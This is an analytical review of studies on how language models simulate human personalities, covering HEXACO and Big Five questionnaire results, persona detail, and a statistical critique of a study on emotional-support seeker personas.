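A language model probably learns its trait structure from the way people write about one another. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, looked for that structure inside a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. They had it write the behaviour of characters at opposite ends of 385 trait scales, such as joyful and miserable, and recorded how its internal activity differed between the two ends. The relations among those 385 differences correlated at .77 with the relations among traits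 in millions of volunteers' ratings of fictional characters. However, the volunteers were rating characters like Severus Snape, and people don't describe themselves as they describe villains. That may be one reason slyness, deceit and lack of scruple go together so closely in GPT-4's personas.

### Checking the words against a questionnaire

Mercer and colleagues next gave the same personas the 100-statement HEXACO inventory (HEXACO-100) and correlated the scores with six of the ten word factors. They also had three other models answer the questionnaire from the same biographies. The word factors always came from GPT-4's adjective ratings, so the other models' columns show how well their questionnaire answers agree with those ratings.

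| HEXACO-100 score | Word factor | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Phi-4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | Dishonesty | −.814 | −.768 | −.851 | −.214 |
| Emotionality | Gendered emotionality | .686 | .734 | .557 | .117 |
| Extraversion | Introversion | −.833 | −.773 | −.840 | −.231 |
| Agreeableness | Disagreeableness | −.873 | −.868 | −.882 | −.360 |
| Conscientiousness | Unconscientiousness | −.934 | −.928 | −.896 | −.368 |
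| Openness to Experience | Unscholarly | −.447 | −.433 | −.278 | −.013 |
| Average, ignoring signs | | .765 | .751 | .712 | .217 |

Most of the correlations are negative because the researchers named the factors after their low poles. A persona with a high score for Dishonesty ought to have a low one for Honesty-Humility, so −.814 is strong agreement. (The paper's table gives .712 as Phi-4's average, though its six values average .717.)

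Agreement between GPT-4's two sets of answers isn't very informative, since GPT-4 also wrote the biographies. Claude's result is better evidence because Claude comes from a different company and produced nearly the same results from the same biographies, although the three stated personality facts must have helped. Phi-4's agreement is less independent, because its training drew on GPT-4. Llama 3.2, by far the smallest of the four models, barely agreed with GPT-4.

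The Emotionality comparison used only the gendered factor. The correlation was .686, which squares to .47, so nearly half of the variation in GPT-4's Emotionality scores overlaps with how feminine or masculine the persona is. In the 18 countries that García and colleagues studied, gender accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation. The factor isn't identical to gender, since it also includes words such as "rugged" and "maternal", but the gap suggests that GPT-4 exaggerated the difference between men and women. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo had seemed to understate it.

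Later models also differ in how well they reproduce the relations between traits. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) instructed three models to play personas with each HEXACO trait set to high, low or unspecified. They set the traits independently, so correlations between traits in the answers came largely from the model. They compared these correlations with those of 500 people, 100 from each of five countries or regions. The human groups' patterns matched one another at .558. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the human pattern at .432, and Llama 3.1 8B practically didn't match it, at .056. The human figure is a rather low ceiling for the models, because correlations from groups of 100 are noisy and most correlations between HEXACO traits are small. GPT-4o-mini came close to the human level on a simpler measure, whether each correlation had the right sign.

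Feng and colleagues also examined how instructions to change one trait affected the other five. The other traits moved somewhat as they would in people when the instruction was to be low on a trait, but this resemblance disappeared in all three models when the instruction was to be high.

### A population without dishonest people

Mercer and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to invent another population, this time giving people a "profession" rather than an "occupation". These people had only 83 different jobs and included 20 architects, 20 entrepreneurs and 15 graphic designers. Introversion was almost the same as in the census population, with 26 of its 30 leading words in common, but Honesty-Humility didn't appear.

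The researchers trace this to the biographies. GPT-4 had given the professionals mild faults, such as bad time management or trouble with work-life balance. All of them gave identical answers to 44 adjectives, up from seven, including "dishonest", "deceitful" and "treacherous". Factor analysis relies on differences between people, so a trait can't form a factor if everyone gives the same answer. The researchers corrected the problem for the census population and got a broader range of faults. Dishonesty was then the largest factor in both the six- and ten-factor solutions.

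The populations also differed in their jobs, so the comparison doesn't prove that the faults made the difference, though they are the most likely explanation. If the only fault in Maggie's biography is that she manipulates people, GPT-4 will rate her as sly, sneaky and devious. The strength of the Dishonesty factor may therefore come as much from one line of the biographies as from GPT-4's general picture of human personality.

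### Opposites and contradictions

The researchers checked each persona's ratings for contradictions by comparing 342 pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "unkind". A pair scored 1 if its two ratings mirrored each other exactly on the nine-point scale, and 0.125 less for each step they were off. The average score was 0.812, or about one and a half steps off. A persona with every word rated at the midpoint would apparently score a perfect 1, so a high score doesn't show that a persona has a distinctive personality.

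Some of the failures involved obscure words. Over 80 per cent of personas rated both "derogatory" and "underogatory" extremely inaccurate, and the only use of "underogatory" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* dates from 1659. A repeat of the study could leave such words out by using *Personality Trait Descriptors* (2022), which records how widely known each of the 1,710 adjectives is among American adults.

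Gendered words did nearly as badly. "Ladylike" and "unladylike" scored 0.289 because nearly all the male personas rejected both. Female personas did the same with "manly" and "unmanly". Mercer and colleagues see this as a rigid gender bias in the model, and they may be right. But many real men would also say that neither "ladylike" nor "unladylike" describes them, so it's hard to count this as an error without human ratings.

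"Impressionable" and "unimpressionable" scored 0.309 for a different reason. Personas accepted both words, explaining the first as openness to new ideas and the second as not being easily swayed. This looks like the familiar tendency towards flattering answers, but reverse-scoring wouldn't remove it because the model gave each word a flattering meaning.

### More detail, steadier scores

Personas with longer biographies contradicted themselves less. The personal trainer was among the least consistent and Maggie among the most. But the differences were small, with the personas' averages ranging only from about 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-4 decided how long to make each biography, so the longer ones may have differed in other ways.

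*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger design, comparing full and shortened descriptions of the same person. The model DeepSeek V3 completed a 120-statement Big Five questionnaire 300 times from the full description of each of five personas. It did the same from shortened versions that kept little beyond basics such as age, gender and occupation. A clustering algorithm then sorted the shuffled results by persona, using only the scores. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect sort, it scored .73 for the short descriptions and .98 for the full ones.

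Most of the pairs Bai and colleagues tested were already easy to tell apart using the short versions. Nearly all the improvement was in one pair of similar personas, for which the measure rose from .08 to .92. The average scores of those two personas had moved only slightly further apart, so the repeated answers must have bunched more tightly around each average. This is better evidence of steadiness than the measure Bai and colleagues emphasise, the coefficient of variation of each answer set's distance from the persona's average. That coefficient is the standard deviation of the distances divided by their mean, so it stays the same if every answer moves halfway towards the average.

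### Is a steadier persona a more accurate one?

Suppose a persona description includes only that a man is 52 and drives a bus, and the model adds that he hates parties. His Extraversion score will probably fall and vary less from run to run. But the model guessed this detail from his age and job, so it provides no new evidence about bus drivers.

Bai and colleagues describe the process in terms of conditional probability, which makes the limitation easy to see. Let *θ* stand for a persona's traits, *s* for a short description and *d* for a longer one that the model writes from it. If the model's guesses are consistent with one another, then

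P(*θ* | *s*) = Σ P(*θ* | *d*) P(*d* | *s*),

where the sum runs over all the longer descriptions that the model might have written. Each longer description can make the traits more certain. Averaged over all of them, though, the model is back where it started, including any mistakes in its original idea of a bus driver.

Nonetheless, Bai and colleagues found that groups of personas became more realistic. They compared the average Big Five scores of 600 personas at different ages with human averages. The overall distance between the two was 70.25 for standard model-written personas, 63.45 when they told the model to answer honestly and not to seem perfect, 51.21 when the model wrote each persona as a character in a novel, and 23.75 for characters from published fiction. The researchers conclude that a simulation needs only detail and realism.

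The conditions differed in more than detail, so they don't isolate its effect. The instruction to answer honestly added no detail. The novel-writing prompt asked for fears and inner lives, which standard personas may have lacked. The published characters were different people, invented by humans, and the model may have read about them in training. The traits also didn't all improve steadily. The distance for Extraversion rose from 21.05 to 24.39, then to 30.80 in the novel-writing condition, before falling to 13.77 for the published characters. It is safer to conclude that DeepSeek's usual personas are too admirable and that less idealised descriptions help.

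Extra detail in a persona can also make predictions less accurate. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) used personas to predict whether companies' social media posts would attract high or low engagement. The predictions were right 61.80 per cent of the time with personas that gave only an age and a gender, 52.66 per cent with detailed customer profiles generated by a model, and 50.74 per cent with detailed profiles defined by the brands' experts. In one model, Qwen-72B, the average distance between the internal representations of different personas fell by nearly 60 per cent as the descriptions became richer. This doesn't contradict Bai and colleagues' clustering result, because a persona can become more repeatable while a whole population of personas becomes more alike. Predicting engagement is also a very different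 task from filling in a personality questionnaire. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested simulations of how people change their opinions, and found that removing demographic and personality details from personas had no consistent effect on accuracy.

Detail is more useful when it comes from a real person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* describes personas based on interviews with 1,052 people about their lives. These personas reproduced the participants' answers to a large social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For instance, if someone gave the same answer to 80 per cent of the questions both times, the persona would match that person's original answers on 68 per cent of the questions.

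The kind of detail also matters. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave recent models different amounts of information about real survey participants and had them predict those people's answers to Big Five questionnaires. The models predicted best overall when given everything known about a person, but they did nearly as well with a smaller set of facts related to the Big Five. They did poorly with demographics alone.

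In the first of the two datasets, Gemma-4-31B-it sorted the statements into the expected five traits with every kind of input, including demographics alone. It could therefore produce the right trait structure while inferring individuals' traits poorly. No model in that dataset matched people on how strongly each statement was linked to its trait. The links were often too strong, much like the loadings of GPT-4's adjectives.

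## Personas from emotional support conversations scored on two inventories

In *From Personas to Talks*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models infer coherent traits for people who had asked for emotional support online. They had models score each person's personality and communication style, then checked whether the two sets of scores were consistent. Their better-known test, which compares traits before and after a conversation is generated, uses the same scoring method.

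The paper first appeared in February 2025 with the correlations discussed below, and the researchers presented it at a conference that November. They used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, all small models from 2024.

### From a cry for help to a persona card

The personas were based on people in three existing datasets. ESConv contains conversations between a seeker, who has a problem, and a supporter. CAMS and Dreaddit contain Reddit posts about mental health and stress. GPT-4o-mini read each conversation or post and filled in a persona card for the person with the problem. Wu and colleagues made no cards for supporters, who say little about themselves.

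One card reads roughly as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Age | young |
| Gender | male |
| Occupation | professional worker |
| Socio-demographic description | A 23-year-old who earns nearly six figures and lives in his own apartment with a dog. He has friends and exercises regularly, but he feels empty and struggles with his mental health. |
| Problem | Severe depression after a painful breakup with a close friend, with remorse and guilt. |

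A model then filtered out cards that were too vague, leaving 1,155 from ESConv, 1,140 from CAMS and 730 from Dreaddit. The ESConv descriptions average 57 words and the problems 34. Of the 1,155 ESConv cards, 901 give an age and 926 an occupation, but only 417 give a gender. The models therefore usually lacked the persona's gender, which is the demographic detail that best predicts Emotionality in real people.

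Some of the guessing had already happened by this stage. The extraction prompt, which Wu and colleagues print in an appendix, tells the model to make up a suitable occupation if the text doesn't mention one, and to combine the dialogue with "your own speculations" when describing the person. (The printed prompt also asks for the supporter's persona, which must be a slip or a different version, since the cards plainly describe seekers.)

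The filter required the socio-demographic description to include the person's emotions and what they were going through, so nearly every description that passed was of someone having a bad time. The young man's card, for example, has much more about how he feels this month than about what he is usually like.

### Six sentences, then 156 statements

The next step follows Ji and colleagues, except that the model, not the researchers, chose each persona's traits. From the socio-demographic description and an explanation of the six HEXACO dimensions, the model wrote one sentence per dimension about what the person tends to do in daily life. It did the same for six communication styles. These sentences went into the card.

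The model then read the card and rated from 1 to 5 how much the person would agree with each statement in two questionnaires, with one statement per prompt. The questionnaires were the HEXACO-60 and the Communication Styles Inventory (CSI), which Reinout de Vries and colleagues published in 2013. *Psychometric Properties and a Preliminary Validation Study of the Italian Brief Version* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2020) reports that the CSI has 96 statements, 16 for each style, and that its scales had a Cronbach's alpha between .82 and .88 in the original samples. With 156 statements per persona, each model gave about 180,000 ratings for ESConv alone.

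Another card in the paper describes a teenage student stuck in remote learning during the COVID-19 pandemic, lonely because friends are far away and a roommate is busy with her boyfriend. The student scored 4.0 for Agreeableness on the HEXACO-60, and 1.9 for Verbal Aggressiveness and 3.8 for Emotionality on the CSI.

Like Serapio-García and colleagues, Wu and colleagues removed nearly all the randomness from the answers, so they did not test repeatability. When they conclude that models infer "stable traits", they mean that scores on the two questionnaires correlate.

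### The six expected pairs

De Vries and colleagues found that each HEXACO dimension correlates most strongly with one communication style. For example, extraverts are expressive, and agreeable people are seldom verbally aggressive. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if a model infers coherent traits, its scores should correlate most strongly for the same six pairs.

They print only the pairs, not the human correlations. Diotaiuti and colleagues describe the CSI's links with personality as medium to strong. By the usual convention in psychology, that would mean roughly .3 or higher, which is a loose standard for judging a model.

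The table gives the ESConv results. Where a trait correlated more strongly with some other style, that style is in brackets.

| HEXACO trait | Expected style | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Expressiveness | .54 | .63 | .28 (Emotionality, −.33) |
| Conscientiousness | Preciseness | .34 (Emotionality, −.36) | .48 | .55 |
| Agreeableness | Verbal Aggressiveness | −.39 | −.59 | −.19 |
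| Openness to Experience | Questioningness | .47 | .46 | .32 |
| Emotionality | Emotionality | .45 | .32 | .48 |
| Honesty-Humility | Impression Manipulativeness | −.18 (Questioningness, −.27) | −.37 (Verbal Aggressiveness, −.42) | −.13 (Verbal Aggressiveness, −.20) |
| Average, ignoring signs | | .40 | .48 | .33 |

All eighteen correlations have the expected sign. The strongest correlations matched the expected pairs in four of six cases for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, and in five for Claude. Chance would produce one match on average, so the models link personality to the way people talk with some consistency.

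None of the models passed on Honesty-Humility. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with the expected style ranking third, behind Questioningness and Expressiveness (−.24). It missed narrowly on Conscientiousness (.34 against −.36), and I wouldn't take that result alone as strong evidence either way.

 Conscientiousness missed by a similar margin on the other two datasets, however.

### Reading across and reading down

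On the six expected pairs, Claude's average correlation is higher than GPT-4o-mini's on ESConv, on CAMS (.49 against .46) and, barely, on Dreaddit (.47 against .46). Wu and colleagues nevertheless rank GPT-4o-mini first, writing that it has the strongest correlations on all three datasets. On ESConv, the gap between the expected pairs and the other thirty is also wider for Claude. Ignoring signs, those thirty correlations average .16 for Claude and .18 for GPT-4o-mini.

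The ranking makes more sense if the researchers started from each style and looked for its closest personality trait, although their stated rule starts from a trait and looks for its closest style. The two searches can give different answers. In GPT-4o-mini's ESConv results, two styles are closer to Honesty-Humility than Impression Manipulativeness is, but no trait is closer to Impression Manipulativeness than Honesty-Humility is.

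Counting both ways across all the correlations that Wu and colleagues report for the three datasets gives this:

| Model | Correct pairs, starting from the trait | Correct pairs, starting from the style | Average size of expected correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 of 18 | 18 of 18 | .44 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13 of 18 | 14 of 18 | .48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 18 | 13 of 18 | .36 |

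GPT-4o-mini gets a perfect score on one measure and ranks last on the other. Llama, which the paper treats as one of the weaker models, ranks first when the search starts from the trait. There is little basis for calling any model the best, because the rankings depend so much on the direction of the search.

GPT-4o-mini's perfect column is also partly due to weak competing correlations. Its correlation of −.18 between Honesty-Humility and Impression Manipulativeness accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation, and is the strongest for that style only because the style was almost unrelated to everything else. Perhaps a paragraph about a lonely student gives a model little basis for deciding whether the student uses charm to get favours.

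Some of the paper's commentary doesn't match its numbers. It says Llama's results imply that verbally aggressive seekers are more extraverted, but the correlation is negative (−.21). It also says Claude wrongly links Questioningness with Conscientiousness, but that correlation is only .04. The paper evidently means Extraversion, where the correlation is .50. A note under GPT-4o-mini's ESConv results gives every *p*-value as below 0.01, but with 1,155 personas a correlation has to be about .08 or larger to reach that level, and six of the 36 are smaller.

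### Personality or distress?

The models also disagree about pairs other than the expected ones. In GPT-4o-mini's ESConv results, people who talk emotionally tend to be introverted (−.39) and careless (−.36). Llama's results are similar. In Claude's, emotional talk is almost uncorrelated with Extraversion (.07). The gap is wider on Dreaddit, where the correlation is −.55 for GPT-4o-mini and .13 for Claude. All three models worked from cards that GPT-4o-mini had extracted, so the difference must come from the sentences they wrote and the answers they gave.

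One possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini was partly scoring how distressed each person was. Someone with severe depression may well talk about their feelings, see fewer friends and neglect their work. If a model treats these as permanent traits, it will give the person high Emotionality, low Extraversion and low Conscientiousness together. That would account for the near miss on Conscientiousness. It would also fit GPT-4o-mini's tendency to link Expressiveness with nearly every desirable trait, including Openness (.41), Conscientiousness (.34) and Agreeableness (.21).

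This is a guess, but it is easy to test. A researcher could have a reader rate the severity of each problem, then check how much of the correlation between traits and styles remains among people with about equally severe problems. The researcher could also test it by rewriting the cards without the problem or the emotions.

### Why the two questionnaires were likely to agree

A larger problem is that the same model wrote the trait sentences and then answered both questionnaires from them. If it writes that the lonely student "tends to withdraw from others", it will probably disagree with HEXACO statements about enjoying company and with CSI statements about talking a lot. Extraversion and Expressiveness would then agree because both are low, even though the student may be very sociable. In the original conversation, the student says "I need people" and, when the supporter mentions video calls,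 suggests a pyjama party on Zoom.

A little algebra shows how far agreement and accuracy can come apart. Let *t* be a person's real level of a trait and *b* the model's mistake about that person, so that the model's idea of them is *m* = *t* + *b*. Each questionnaire score is this idea plus some noise of its own:

*H* = *m* + *e*₁ and *C* = *m* + *e*₂.

If the mistakes and the noise are unrelated to anything else, and the noise is equally large in both scores, the correlation between the questionnaires is

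*r*(*H*, *C*) = var(*m*) / (var(*m*) + var(*e*)),

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Say var(*m*) is 4 and var(*e*) is 1. The questionnaires then correlate at .80, whatever *m* consists of. If the model makes no mistakes, its HEXACO score correlates with the person's real trait at √(4/5), or .89. If only a quarter of the variance in *m* comes from the real person, the figure drops to √(1/5), or .45. If the model's idea has nothing to do with the person, it is 0, and the questionnaires still agree at .80.

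Using one model to answer the HEXACO-60 and another to answer the CSI, each from its own trait sentences, would remove some of this shared error with little extra work. It wouldn't remove errors that both models make. For example, if both infer introversion from depression, their scores for the student will still agree.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the models may have affected accuracy compared with real people. They could not measure this because their datasets had no questionnaire scores from the seekers. ESConv also came from crowdworkers, and the paper lists invented problems as one weakness of such data.

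### Checking against people's own answers

A proper test would need people to hold a real support conversation and fill in both questionnaires themselves, ideally on another day so that the mood of the conversation doesn't affect their answers. The model would see only the conversation. For each trait, the researchers would correlate the model's scores with the people's own and check whether the model's average was too high or too low. Ratings from friends would also help. Getting people to fill in questionnaires like these isn't hard. Ahmed and Naqvi, in *Personality Traits and Communication Styles Among University Students*, gave students in Islamabad the CSI and a Big Five questionnaire. But estimating a correlation of .3 to within about .1 either way requires around 320 people.

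The closest study so far is *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), which used interviews with 555 American adults recruited for research on coping with events such as illness or stress at work. The participants talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and in the same session they answered the BFI-10, a Big Five questionnaire with two statements per trait. After excluding incomplete answers, the researchers compared 518 people's scores with estimates from GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

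The estimates were poor. The highest correlation was .25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded .15 on any other trait. Llama's correlations for extraversion and neuroticism were slightly negative, at −.10. All three models' correlations were negative for the single statement "is outgoing, sociable". The acquaintances in Ashton and Lee's study did far better, though they had years of contact to draw on and a much longer questionnaire.

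Zhu and colleagues ran the interviews three times through GPT-4o Mini, the model Wu and colleagues used. Its judgments of people's traits were mostly wrong, but they hardly changed from run to run. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between repeated scores and has a maximum of 1, ranged from .81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness.

With about 100 words of interview, GPT-4o Mini's correlations for most traits were below .06. With about 1,000 words, they rose to roughly .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness, and the full interview did no better. Wu and colleagues' cards contain around 90 words of description, which may be too little to infer traits well. The comparison is rough, because a summary contains more information than an excerpt of the same length.

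The low correlations must be partly due to the BFI-10, which measures each trait imprecisely because it uses only two statements per trait. That imprecision doesn't explain why the models so often rated people as more agreeable and conscientious than those people rated themselves, which looks like the flattering slant in de Winter and colleagues' invented population.

Models infer personality better when they can ask questions designed to reveal it. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash held twenty short conversations with each of 33 people, four designed around each Big Five trait. For example, it opened one by asking whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A separate scoring step then estimated the traits from all twenty transcripts. The estimates' correlations with a 50-statement questionnaire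 ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion.

These figures are very uncertain because the sample had only 33 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for agreeableness, for example, runs from about .04 to .64. The researchers also call the two methods statistically equivalent for three traits because the average scores didn't differ significantly, but a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. Participants rated both sets of results at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, which suggests people will accept a profile that differs noticeably from their own answers.

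Most of the earlier results that Matšenas and colleagues cite fall between those of these two studies. Correlations were .29 to .33 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 given Facebook posts, and averaged .37 for a model trained to predict HEXACO traits from job interview answers. Seekers in a support conversation talk about their problems, as Zhu and colleagues' participants did, and nobody asks them about their tidiness or their taste in travel. So the lower figures are probably the better guide for Wu and colleagues' personas, at least with models of that generation.

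## Emotionality and extraversion before and after a generated conversation

In the second part of their study, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 new personas and had the same three models write a conversation in which each persona asked for emotional support. They then scored each persona again from the conversation. Emotionality was higher afterwards and Extraversion lower with all three models, while the distributions of scores on the other four HEXACO dimensions were similar before and after. The researchers conclude that personas keep their traits "with only slight shifts". However, they compared the scores only as groups, so their results don't show whether individual personas kept their traits.

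### An injured athlete, scored twice

The personas came from Persona Hub, a very large collection of short descriptions for generating synthetic data. One was "a fearless and highly trained athlete" who can perform complex and dangerous physical sequences. A model expanded this line into a description of the athlete's background, with details such as age, gender and occupation. As in the first experiment, it then wrote sentences about the athlete's traits and answered the HEXACO-60 and the Communication Styles Inventory. Those answers gave the "before" scores.

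Next, a model wrote both sides of a support conversation. The prompt contained the athlete's description and instructions to work out what emotional challenges such a person might face. The athlete's challenge involved an injury. The chat had to be casual and specific, and every reply from the supporter had to use one of eight strategies, such as asking a question or offering a suggestion.

A model then read the conversation and wrote a new description of the seeker. It used that description to write new trait sentences and answer both questionnaires again, which gave the "after" scores. Unlike the "before" scores, these also depended on the model-written conversation and the new description, either of which could have changed them.

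The "before" and "after" descriptions also came from different instructions. The prompt for expanding a Persona Hub line doesn't mention feelings, while the first experiment's filter required descriptions to include emotions. If Wu and colleagues reused that filter, it alone would have made the "after" descriptions more emotional.

It also isn't clear which model did the extracting. The results are labelled with the name of the model that generated the dialogues, but GPT-4o-mini had extracted all the cards in the first experiment. If it did so again, a tendency in its extractions could have produced the same shift in all three sets of results.

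### How slight is "slight"?

Wu and colleagues present the scores as plots, without giving the average changes or any statistical tests. They report a similar pattern for communication styles. They also write that the shifts influence the dialogue, but they didn't test this, since they only compared scores from before and after the dialogue and never varied the shift itself.

Half a point on a five-point scale is most of a standard deviation in Ashton and Lee's samples, so a small change in score can be large relative to how much people differ.

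Changing a few answers can produce a shift of that size. Of the ten Emotionality statements in the HEXACO-60, three concern fear of physical danger, two concern worry, two concern dependence on others and three concern sentimental attachment. Suppose the athlete originally scores 1 on each fear statement, 2 on each statement about worry or dependence, and 3 on each about sentiment. These ratings total 20, for an Emotionality score of 2.0. After the conversation about the injury, a reader might raise the four ratings for worry and dependence to 4 and leave the rest unchanged. The score rises to 2.8, although the athlete is just as fearless as before.

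Extraversion would likewise fall by half a point if the five ratings for self-esteem and cheerfulness each dropped by one, though the athlete could still be happy to speak to a large crowd.

The seeker's role also counts as evidence of Emotionality. Lee and Ashton describe people who score high on dependence as wanting to share their difficulties with someone who will encourage and comfort them, which is almost the definition of a seeker. Low scorers feel able to deal with problems without help or advice, so they would rarely start a conversation like this. The experiment therefore required the most self-reliant personas to behave, at least once, like dependent ones.

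### Two shifts that may be one

Emotionality and Extraversion are also the two HEXACO traits most closely related to Big Five neuroticism. The table lists Ashton and Lee's correlations for students next to Wu and colleagues' results.

| HEXACO trait | Correlation with neuroticism in students | Personas after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionality | .53 | higher |
| Extraversion | −.51 | lower |
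| Agreeableness | −.17 | similar |
| Conscientiousness | −.09 | similar |
| Honesty-Humility | .07 | similar |
| Openness to Experience | .05 | similar |

If the seekers differed from the original personas only by being one standard deviation more neurotic, these correlations would predict a rise of about half a standard deviation in Emotionality and an equal fall in Extraversion. No other trait would move by more than about a sixth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to see in a plot. General distress could therefore explain both why the personas became more emotional and why they became less extraverted. The prediction is rough because the correlations describe differences between people, which needn't match changes within one person.

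Studies of distressed people mostly fit this account. *The impact of anxiety and depression levels on the Big Five* reports that depression scores correlated .47 with neuroticism and −.19 with extraversion. In *The effects of adverse childhood experiences on depression and suicidal behaviors*, patients with major depression were more neurotic and less extraverted than people in a control group.

The two studies had different results for conscientiousness. In the first, it correlated with depression at −.21, slightly more strongly than extraversion did. The second found no significant difference in conscientiousness between patients and controls. Wu and colleagues' steady Conscientiousness scores are therefore weak evidence either way. Neither study shows how much of the personality difference linked to depression is lasting. Introverted people may be more likely to become depressed, and depression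 may make people less outgoing.

### A bad week, read as a personality

Wu and colleagues suggest that seekers become more emotional and less outgoing because they are dealing with emotional issues. If so, the conversation shows a temporary state rather than a change in character. The athlete, for example, is frightened about their career, as many confident athletes would be.

That plausibly explains part of the result, but most HEXACO-60 items are about what a person is generally like, so a bad week raises the score only if the model treats it as typical. The procedure makes this likely. The extracted description might mention that the athlete is anxious about recovering. The next prompt uses that description to ask what the person tends to do in daily life. The model could easily turn "is anxious about recovering" into "tends to worry", which would then affect its other answers. It also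 had to rate every statement, even when one conversation about an injury gave it too little evidence.

The supporter may have added to the effect, because one of the eight strategies is to put the seeker's feelings into words. If the supporter tells the athlete that they sound terrified of never competing again, the extracting model can use that strong statement of emotion even if the athlete said very little.

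### Did the writer know the traits?

Wu and colleagues write that they generated the conversations from the "enriched personas", which include the trait sentences. But the prompt they print has a slot only for the background description. If that prompt is complete, the model wrote the conversations without being given the scores that the experiment was supposed to preserve. The prompt for a later experiment in the same paper does include the scores, so the researchers may have left them out here on purpose, or the printed prompt may be incomplete.

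Without the scores, the model could still infer something about the athlete's personality from the word "fearless" in the original line, but most of the rest would be guesswork. Similar scores before and after the conversation would then mean that two readings of the same description had led to similar guesses. This is a useful test of whether the model's associations are consistent, but it doesn't test whether assigned traits survive a conversation.

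Missing traits would let the model give the character any temperament that suited the scene. They don't by themselves explain why Emotionality rose rather than fell, but the prompt specified a scene about emotional difficulty.

Other simulations suggest that such gaps matter. In *PatientAct* (2026), simulated therapy clients each talked to the same artificial therapist for 15 turns. The researchers concluded that the quality of a client's profile strongly affected realism, and that mechanisms for changing the client's behaviour during the conversation couldn't make up for a shallow profile.

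### The usual help-seeker

When a description leaves gaps, a model may fill them with a standard portrayal of someone seeking help. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) criticises existing simulators for failing to capture how differently real seekers behave and for often making simulated seekers too cooperative. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts also found a simulated client overly agreeable, shallow in its choice of topics and more grammatical than a real person in distress.

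A conversation from Wu and colleagues' later experiment fits this description. A lonely student either welcomes each of the supporter's suggestions or says it has already worked, whereas real people who ask for advice are often much harder to help.

This evidence concerns cooperation, though, not worry or low spirits. HEXACO Agreeableness includes willingness to go along with other people's suggestions, so a habit of writing compliant seekers should have raised that score, but Wu and colleagues report no such change. The original personas may already have been too agreeable for the score to rise much. Even so, the habit explains this shift less well than the upsetting topic does.

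The starting scores could also be part of the problem. Models tend to invent admirable people, such as the hard-working population in de Winter and colleagues' study. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* reports that biases in model-written personas can make simulated election forecasts and opinion surveys differ significantly from real outcomes. If the expanded personas were too cheerful and untroubled, the conversation might have moved them closer to real people. Wu and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, so "shift" here doesn't mean a move away from correct scores.

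### Conversations with no persona at all

Wu and colleagues also generated conversations without a predefined persona and scored the seekers in the same way. They used principal component analysis to plot each seeker's scores as a point in two dimensions. The seekers without personas clustered more tightly than those with personas.

Persona descriptions therefore influence the seeker in the dialogue. This rules out the most extreme version of the habit explanation, in which the model writes the same person every time. But the seekers' different problems could produce the wider range without any difference in temperament. A reader might rate an athlete with a torn ligament and a teacher with an unruly class differently even if both reacted to trouble in the same way.

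The plot also doesn't connect each seeker's score after the conversation to its original score. A bold persona and a timid one might still be far apart after their conversations, but the bold one might now look timid, and the plot wouldn't show the change.

If seekers without personas averaged high on Emotionality and low on Extraversion, and those with personas had moved from their original scores towards those averages, the same data would also suggest that the model pulls seekers towards a default character. The two-dimensional plot can't show this because each axis mixes several traits, but the two groups' average scores on each trait would be enough.

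### When the distribution stays and the people move

Suppose three personas score 2, 3 and 4 on Conscientiousness before a conversation and 4, 2 and 3 afterwards. Both sets contain the same three numbers, so their averages and distributions are identical. But the least conscientious persona is now the most conscientious and the other two have each dropped a point, so the correlation between the two sets is −0.5.

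The same thing could happen with a thousand personas. If somebody shuffled the "after" scores at random among the personas, a plot of the two distributions wouldn't change, but the correlation would fall to about 0. Wu and colleagues' plots would therefore look the same whether the model preserved each persona's Conscientiousness or moved it to a different persona.

The amount of movement that such a plot can hide is easy to calculate. If scores have the same standard deviation *s* before and after, and the two sets correlate at *r*, then the standard deviation of the individual changes is

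*s* √(2(1 − *r*)).

With a human-like *s* of 0.6, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.27 points if *r* is .9, 0.60 if it is .5 and 0.85 if it is 0. In the last case, changes of a whole point would be common, even if the average hadn't changed.

Conversely, a uniform rise in Emotionality would not change how the personas rank on it, so the two traits that Wu and colleagues single out as shifting could be the ones that best preserve the differences between personas. The published results are not enough to tell whether they are.

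### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most useful check would be to correlate the personas' scores from before and after the conversation for each trait. The researchers already have both sets of scores, so they would need no new conversations. With 1,000 personas, they could estimate a correlation near .5 to within about .05. *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (2025) includes a similar check on individual personas. In that study, researchers set each Big Five trait to high or low and had other models infer the settings from the dialogue. How well the traits showed in the dialogue varied significantly with the combination of models and the discourse setting.

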